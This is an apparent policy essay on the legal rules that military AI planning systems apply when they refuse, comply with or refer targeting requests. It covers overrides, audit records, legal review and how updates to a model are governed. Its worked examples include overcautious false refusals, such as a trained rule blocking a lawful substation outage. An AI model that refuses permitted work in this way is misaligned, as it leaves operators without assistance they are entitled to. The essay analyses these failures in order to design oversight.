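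If the statute expressly includes hospitals, no interpretation will remove the conflict. The best argument for following the statute is that elected legislators have considered the question and a machine would be overruling them. US courts also apply a later statute over an earlier treaty that conflicts with it. However, the treaty still binds the state, and the people who carry out the attack may be committing a war crime. The machine should refuse when the statute requires something that IHL absolutely prohibits. If the meaning of either rule is open to serious dispute, the machine should refer the request to a lawyer. The statute remains in force after a refusal, and the decision stays with people who can answer for it in court.

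### A combined rule and six requests

Each of the three approaches is useful for part of the problem, and a designer could combine them in this order:

1. A named lawyer tells the system whether an armed conflict exists and which laws apply. The task then determines which checks the system runs.
2. The system refuses any request that breaches an absolute prohibition of IHL, whatever the other standards say.
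3. It checks the remaining prohibitions in IHL, domestic law, the ROE and the developer's signed contract. It refuses clear breaches and refers doubtful ones, using the certainty thresholds for that task.
4. A request to use force also needs a permission in the ROE, as in Arkin's design. The right of self-defence can serve as a standing permission.
5. If one standard requires what another forbids, the system refers the request and attaches both rules. Step 2 still takes priority.

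The developer's limits count here only if they are in the contract, because the customer has then seen them and agreed to them.

Suppose this system serves an American drone team in a conflict that Congress has authorised. The mission's ROE let the team attack hostile forces and their equipment inside the town, and disable the substation. The limit of five civilian casualties without the force commander's approval still applies. The developer's contract forbids weapon release without a human decision and surveillance of Americans. The model also has a trained rule, meant for ordinary customers, against helping anyone attack a power grid. The table shows the result of applying each standard alone. The ROE column covers the mission's rules but not the American standing rules.

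| Request | IHL | Domestic law | ROE | Developer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a strike on an enemy gun 300 metres outside the town, with no civilians nearby | Comply: military objective | Comply: Congress authorised the operation | Refuse: outside the boundary | Comply: a human chose the target |
| Plan a one-hour outage at the substation to silence a radar, with no deaths expected | Comply: clear advantage, little harm | Comply: authorised operation | Comply: the rules allow it | Refuse: trained rule on power grids |
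| Plan to bomb one fighter's parked motorcycle, killing about four civilians | Refuse: excessive harm | Refuse: a department directive requires compliance with IHL | Comply: below the limit of five | Comply: a human chose the target |
| Plan to bomb the command post with nine civilians below | Refer: proportionality needs judgement | Refer: the directive brings in the same test | Refer: the force commander must approve | Comply: a human chose the target |
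| Track a resident of Ohio with purchased location data | Comply: no rule applies | Refer: lawyers dispute whether this needs a warrant | Comply: the rules cover only force | Refuse: the contract forbids it |
| Plan the shooting of fighters who have surrendered | Refuse: absolute prohibition | Refuse: murder under the War Crimes Act | Comply: members of a hostile force | Comply: no limit covers it |

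Developer policy causes a false refusal in the substation case, since the request is lawful and the contract does not forbid it. Using the ROE alone causes missed refusals in the cases of the motorcycle and the surrendered fighters, because the drafters left out the rest of IHL.

The combined rule would refuse to plan the strike on the gun, allow the outage, refuse the motorcycle, refer the command post, and refuse the last two requests. A filter can approve the outage request, but it cannot make the model answer if its training leads it to decline. To allow the outage, the developer would have to find this false refusal in testing and retrain the model before delivery.

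Always applying the strictest rule gives the same results except for the substation. This approach works well here partly because none of the six requests involves a duty to act. A machine that followed only IHL would plan the strike on the gun and track the resident of Ohio.

### What a refusal should record

A refusal should name the rule behind it (or give a reference number if the rule is secret), the rule's source and the person who can deal with it, because the drone team needs to know the rule to choose its next step. If the gun is outside the boundary, the team can ask the force commander to extend the boundary. If the model will not plan the outage, the team should report a fault and use another system. If the request is to shoot prisoners, the team must drop it.

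In Arkin's 2009 work, each rule in the governor has a field for its origin and a description in plain language. Arkin and colleagues want the system to explain its refusals to the people in charge. Their answer to whether it should refuse unethical orders is "an unequivocal yes".

Explicit rules make such explanations reliable, because the program can report the condition that blocked the request. A language model that refuses because of its training can give a plausible legal reason afterwards, but that reason may have played no part in the refusal. The record should come from the separate filter where possible, and should mark a refusal as unexplained when no written rule accounts for it. Officers can then send unexplained refusals to the developer instead of debating the law with the model.

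For the gun, a useful record would contain the request and its time, the coordinates the system used, the boundary rule and its version, and the name of the officer who approved that version. If the force commander had moved the boundary ten minutes earlier, a reviewer could see from the version that the machine was working from an old rule. Without it, the reviewer might mistake the refusal for an error in the map.

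People also need a way to correct the machine. Arkin and colleagues propose that one operator can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason, but that allowing an attack the governor has blocked takes two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system first shows each rule that the attack would breach, and the operator must acknowledge every one. It then sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues believe that an override makes the robot an extension of the soldier, and that the people who approve it accept full responsibility.

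This asymmetry makes sense for weapons, since somebody can usually reconsider an attack that did not happen. It suits missile defence less well, because people could die while a second person is being found. A force could name both people before the mission and keep them on duty together.

Naming the officer who overrides a refusal is important because a machine cannot stand trial. If the record lists only "the unit", each officer can later say that another one decided. A named officer also has a reason to read the warning before approving the strike. However, officers may leave false refusals in place because they fear being named in the record. Commanders can reduce that risk by reviewing unchallenged refusals as well as overrides, so that accepting a false refusal is not automatically safer for an officer's career.

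Arkin and his co-authors allow for overriding the laws of war in an "imminent catastrophe", an idea they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer, but add that it may be wise to leave this option out. Leaving it out is better, because IHL contains no general exception for catastrophe, and a commander who wants to break the law can usually describe the situation as a catastrophe. An override should correct the machine's mistakes, such as taking a dummy for a wounded soldier, and should not authorise a violation the machine has identified correctly. Under the ROE, the officer with authority over the rule can change it or grant an approval, and the system should record that as a new permission, not as an override.

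The records can also show which rules need fixing. If officers override 40 of 50 refusals under one rule, and independent reviewers agree with 38 of those overrides, the rule or the data behind it is probably wrong. If the reviewers agree with only five, the officers are more likely to be wrong.

There is little evidence so far on how such procedures affect decisions. Arkin and his co-authors had an experimenter act as a naive user and test their prototype in two scenarios. One was the cemetery, and the other was based on video of a helicopter crew who were told to kill a wounded man. The system displayed the relevant duties and prohibitions both times. The test did not measure whether real operators would read them or act differently as a result.

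## Who settles disagreements about legality before deployment

The combined rule works only if people have already answered the disputed legal questions it depends on. One is whether a refinery is a military objective if it only earns the enemy money from exports. The US government holds that it is, but the ICRC and most scholars disagree. An officer who asks for a strike on such a refinery cannot wait for the dispute to be settled, so a state has to decide beforehand how its system will respond.

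Settling a disagreement about legality before deployment takes three decisions. Lawyers interpret the law and decide, for example, whether export income makes a refinery a lawful target. A responsible official then chooses the reading that the system will apply. This reading may be stricter than the lawyers', because a state can let a human commander attack an object without wanting a machine to help plan the attack. Testers then check whether the system applies the chosen reading correctly.

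People can easily make one of these decisions by accident while making another. If an engineer requires a 70 percent probability that a target is military because that threshold gives the best test score, the engineer has also interpreted the presumption of civilian status. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. A lawyer who approves a system because its written rule is correct has also vouched for software she hasn't tested.

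### What each body can bind

| Body | Whom it can bind | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry's lawyers | The armed forces, if the minister adopts their advice | Strong on IHL, uneven on AI | Low | Days or weeks | Full |
| Government's central legal office | The executive, in some states | Strong on domestic law | Low | Weeks | Full |
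| Legislature | Everyone under domestic law | Depends on staff and witnesses | High if the government's opponents control it | Months or years | Some members |
| Domestic courts | The parties, and later courts through precedent | Strong on law, weak on operations | High | Years | Limited |
| Developer | Its own staff and products | Strong on the model, weak on IHL | Limited by its need for sales | Days | Cleared staff only |
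| Independent panel | Nobody, unless a statute says so | Depends on its members | High if they have secure terms | Weeks | Cleared members only |
| ICRC | Nobody | Very strong on IHL | High | Months or years | Little |
| International courts | States and people within their jurisdiction | Strong on law | High | Years | Little |

Only the ministry's lawyers and the central legal office combine authority, speed and full access to secrets, so they will usually interpret the law. Both work for the government that wants to use the system. The central office can correct a ministry that reads the law too loosely, but it can also overrule one that reads it properly. Its mistakes can last, too: the torture opinion from the US Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) stood for almost two years.

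A legislature could settle the refinery question for its own forces with one sentence in a statute. It could forbid attacks that a treaty might allow, but it could not release the state from the treaty. US federal courts have declined to give advisory opinions since 1793, so the Pentagon cannot ask a judge about the refinery before it deploys a system. Canada's government, by contrast, can put such a question to its Supreme Court.

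Even a court that accepts a military case may leave the assessment to ministers. In February 2024, a Dutch appeals court ordered the state to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because of a clear risk of serious IHL violations. Almost 20 months later, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the minister had to assess that risk and gave the government six weeks to do so.

International bodies are also slow, and they may not reach a definite answer. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The court replied in July 1996 that such threat or use would generally be unlawful, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion for a state whose survival was at stake. The ICRC can publish an interpretation sooner, and its interpretation deserves weight because the ICRC has no strikes of its own to justify,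 but it does not bind an army until the army's state adopts it.

The developer knows best how its model behaves, but it has no authority to interpret a state's treaties. It is also one supplier among several. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies in classified systems. If each company chose its own reading of "military objective", whether the refinery counted as one would depend on which company's model the officer used.

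An independent panel could check the government's reading of the law without taking over its authority. Sweden has had a similar body since the 1970s, a standing delegation with legal, military, medical and technical expertise that reviews its weapons projects. A panel for AI would need members with security clearances and fixed terms. It could work without a veto if the minister had to answer its objections in writing and send both the objections and the answers to a legislative committee.

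### Legal review and legal advisers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974.

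A general-purpose language model fits this procedure badly. In Sari and Evans' analysis, software that gives a commander recommendations is neither a means nor a method of warfare, because it does not determine how the force reaches the target. They think it could reasonably be called a method if it nominates targets and other systems strike them with no further decision in between. The same model, with the same refusal rule, can therefore need a review in one headquarters but not in another.

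A state can avoid that result by reviewing what it uses the model for. If it starts using a translation model to nominate targets, the new task should trigger a review even without a new purchase. The reviewer should also test the refusal rule whenever the system's lawfulness depends on it. For example, if a drone may operate near a hospital only because its software refuses orders to attack the hospital, using it there is unlawful when the software sometimes follows such orders.

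Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". It does not give advisers a veto or require anyone to review software. But a state that relies on referrals needs enough advisers to answer them. Advisers in the field are poorly placed to settle the underlying questions, because each would decide them separately and under pressure.

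### Directive 3000.09 and model updates

The American review of autonomous weapons has an extra stage. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some types are exempt, such as certain human-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but not the legal review.

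The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to 2012 and its latest revision to January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, that revision added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through the process, but imposed no major new limits.

A newer version of the directive may exist. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no public report confirms that the department met it, so the 2023 text is the latest version outsiders can check.

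The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not apply to a model that only plans strikes for a human to approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not cover the use of AI as such or set specific tests for it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, so officials would have to review a model that ranks targets.

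Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's approach suits refusal rules better, since nominating a building as a target can matter as much as releasing the bomb. But it would also bring much more software under review, and officials would need a quick way to clear the harmless parts.

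It is less clear whether a model update reopens a review. Article 36 applies to anything "new" and does not mention software. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews advises states to also review modified weapons. The 2023 directive requires new tests after changes to a weapon's software, and a new senior review if the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from what officials approved. None of these texts fits a language model well, because a small update can change only what the model refuses.

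The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. An update that changes what the system refuses to do would seem to be material. The rule would give officials a chance to compare the old and new versions, but they might approve the update without doing so.

Short deadlines may also leave reviewers too little time to settle disagreements. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November. Ten days may be enough to review a familiar jammer, but it is hardly enough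 to settle a new dispute about which civilian deaths count. The memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, which makes rejecting a request more work than approving it. A fair procedure would require a signed explanation for approvals too.

### What the British ministry should tell industry

Sari and Evans, of the University of Exeter, argue that the UK Ministry of Defence should determine what its legal obligations require, turn them into detailed expectations for particular uses, and discuss them early with the companies developing AI. In its directive on responsible AI, JSP 936, the ministry devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and tells companies to get their own legal advice.

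Sari and Evans accept that a company needs its own lawyers for matters such as patents and contracts. But IHL binds the United Kingdom, and a company cannot decide how the state interprets it. Most British AI firms are small, and many have no lawyer. The law places few direct duties on firms while they design a product. Staff who knowingly help with certain war crimes could be criminally liable, but that liability arises when somebody uses the system, which may be years after an engineer chose a threshold.

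The timing of reviews makes this worse. In a traditional purchase, the ministry conducts its first Article 36 review when it commits money to a project. A start-up with private investors may have a finished product by then. If the review finds a serious problem, the ministry has to pay for a redesign, restrict how forces use the system, or give it up. Sari and Evans expect officials who urgently need the system to press for a looser reading of the law.

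They would give the work to a central team and suggest the ministry's existing legal reviewers. These reviewers already advise some defence clients before formal reviews begin, but they have no mandate to deal with industry in general and little spare capacity. When the article went to press, the ministry was also still revising its manual on the law of armed conflict, and its handbook for AI practitioners lacked the section on legal governance.

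Sari and Evans also warn against confusing law with ethics. Under JSP 936, the effects of AI on people, including those whom British forces target, should be "as positive as possible". Sari and Evans ask whether this means that killing an enemy combatant with the help of AI needs an extra ethical justification. If a developer trained a model to demand one, the model could refuse lawful attacks even though the ministry had never decided that it should.

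The proposal puts interpretation where the legal responsibility lies, and it would spare eight suppliers from each having to devise their own reading of the law. It does less to reduce the risk that the ministry reads the law in its own favour. Sari and Evans are right that states determine what the law demands of them, but a state can be wrong, and a mistake in a central reading would affect every product at once. The detailed expectations should therefore be public where secrecy allows, so that outside lawyers can challenge them.

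### One disputed question from start to finish

A workable procedure could have six steps:

1. Lawyers and engineers list every disputed question that would change the system's answer to a realistic request.
2. They record the rival readings, who holds each one, and the main arguments.
3. The responsible official assigns each kind of request to refuse, comply or refer.
4. Named people sign the interpretation, the choice of reading and the test results separately.
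5. Testers try the system on cases whose answers the lawyers agree on.
6. The ministry reopens the question when the law, the model or its task changes, and on a fixed date in any case.

Suppose the UK buys a planning system from an American company. The engineers ask it about 50 refineries, once using the American reading of "military objective" and once using the majority reading. The answers differ for refineries that produce only for export, so the engineers add that question to the list of disagreements to settle before deployment.

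The lawyers then record both readings. The Protocol binds the UK, and its words "military action" support the majority reading. British practice is less clear. In December 2015 British aircraft struck the Omar oilfield in Syria, and ministers spoke of cutting Islamic State's income. But the group also ran its vehicles on local oil, so either reading could explain the strike. The lawyers advise that the majority reading is better, and one of them writes a dissent.

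The minister might be tempted to have the system refer every disputed refinery to a human. Referral makes sense while a question is open, but a duty lawyer would then face the same abstract dispute at two in the morning, with less time and fewer books. Her answer might differ from her colleague's the night before. If the legal question will be the same every time, the minister should settle it once and keep referral for missing facts. He adopts the majority reading, with these results:

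| What the force knows about the refinery | Response |
|---|---|
| It makes diesel for the enemy's tanks | Comply, if the strike passes the other checks |
| It only earns money from exports | Refuse |
| It only heats homes | Refuse |
| Nobody knows where its fuel goes | Refer to a named intelligence officer and legal adviser |

The chief legal reviewer signs the interpretation of the treaty, the minister signs the choice of which reading to encode, and the head of testing signs the test results. If the system later plans a strike on an exporting refinery, investigators can tell whether somebody misread the treaty, chose a loose reading or missed a software fault.

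For the test, the ministry writes 200 scenarios about refineries. Five military lawyers apply the signed reading to each one separately, whether or not they agree with it. Suppose they all give the same answer in 150 cases: 60 to comply, 60 to refuse and 30 to refer. Their disagreement on the other 50 shows where the signed reading is still unclear.

The system gets 147 of the 150 right, and its three errors are all false refusals. The testers accept it for a trial. It refused all 60 unlawful requests, but by the same calculation as for the German minefield tests, this shows only that its rate of missed refusals is probably below about 5 percent. A system that will plan hundreds of strikes therefore needs a much larger test.

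Three months later the company sends an update that also gets 147 right, but its three errors are plans for strikes that it should have refused. The update is far more dangerous despite having the same score, so testers should compare the versions case by case. Any change from refuse to comply should go back to the lawyers before the update reaches a unit, while the testers can handle most other changes. Rerunning the cases takes little time, so this check could keep up with frequent updates.

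Like the ROE, the signed reading should sit outside the model. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this idea. They would register each AI system to an identified legal person and check each of its acts, as it occurs, against machine-readable legal instruments and the law then in force. This would make it easier to identify whose authority a system acted under. It would not resolve the dispute about the refinery, because somebody would still have to write the instrument. They also list empirical validation among their open questions.

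### When the government replaces its lawyers

The procedure relies on lawyers who can give unwelcome advice. To protect them, Congress in 2004 barred Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the judge advocates general, the senior lawyers of the armed services. The statute does not stop a government from replacing these lawyers.

On 21 February 2025, Hegseth announced that he was seeking new judge advocates general for the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said afterwards that he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and do not act as "roadblocks". He also complained that a small, insulated group of officers had traditionally chosen one another for these posts. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that anyone planning to break the law would first get rid of the lawyers.

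Hegseth's defenders can reasonably appeal to civilian control, since voters do not elect military lawyers and a minister needs advisers he trusts. A lawyer can also be too cautious and block lawful operations. But Hegseth did not publicly identify any mistaken legal advice by the officers he removed. The new lawyers know that he associated their predecessors with roadblocks, which gives them a reason to avoid objecting. The removals do not prove that he planned anything unlawful or that the new lawyers give bad advice.

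A later dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge these disagreements. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command had questioned the legality of the boat strikes before they began, and that more senior officials, including lawyers at OLC, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew of the operations had raised such concerns. A signed record with dissents attached would at least have established who gave what advice.

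In the refinery case, suppose a new minister replaces the chief legal reviewer and wants the American reading. He has the authority to ask for it. Under the procedure, the new reviewer must sign a new interpretation that responds to the reasoning in the old one, and the testers must list every request that the AI previously refused and would now comply with. Both documents then go to the independent panel and to cleared members of a parliamentary committee. The minister can still get the change, but only through a written record that people outside his chain of command will see. Fixed terms for the reviewer and the panel, with removal only for stated cause, would strengthen this protection.

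Developers cannot be relied on to provide this independence. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as aimed at firms that want to limit how the government uses their products. This directive and the split rulings on Anthropic give suppliers good reason to accept whichever interpretation of the law the customer prefers.

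### Congress and the United Nations

Congress may soon write part of the procedure into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would make the review under Directive 3000.09 a statutory requirement, so the department could no longer abolish it by itself. Systems would have to let humans supervise and stop them, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also create a repository of reports on failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

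Senator Mark Kelly sponsored a defense bill amendment intended to keep human authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Congress has separately drafted a section, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that would require the Secretary to notify Congress when the department waives its own rules on autonomous weapons.

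The Senate draft requires systems to comply with international law, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy. That covers much of the combined rule, but as Liang describes it, the draft doesn't name anyone to settle disputes about what those sources mean. The department would presumably keep settling them. The draft also relies on an office for testing whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.

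Neither version had become law by mid-November. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its bill in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran. Democrats then won both chambers in November and will take control on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Reed, who co-sponsored the bill on which the Senate draft is largely based, is in line to chair the committee. If the question is still open in January, he will be better placed to press for that bill's approach, though the president could veto the result.

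A treaty is further away. According to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that draws on press reports, the two-year mandate that the UN conference in Geneva adopted in November is only to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, because some states rejected the word "negotiate". Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. All 128 members must consent to decisions, so any member can block the text.

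Even a successful instrument would probably leave the refinery question to each state, because it would cover weapons that select and attack targets without a human making the final decision, and the planning system leaves that decision to an officer. States that want a shared answer sooner could publish the legal interpretations their systems use and compare them with their allies'. The UK and the United States would then learn that their systems treat exporting refineries differently before they plan a joint strike on one.
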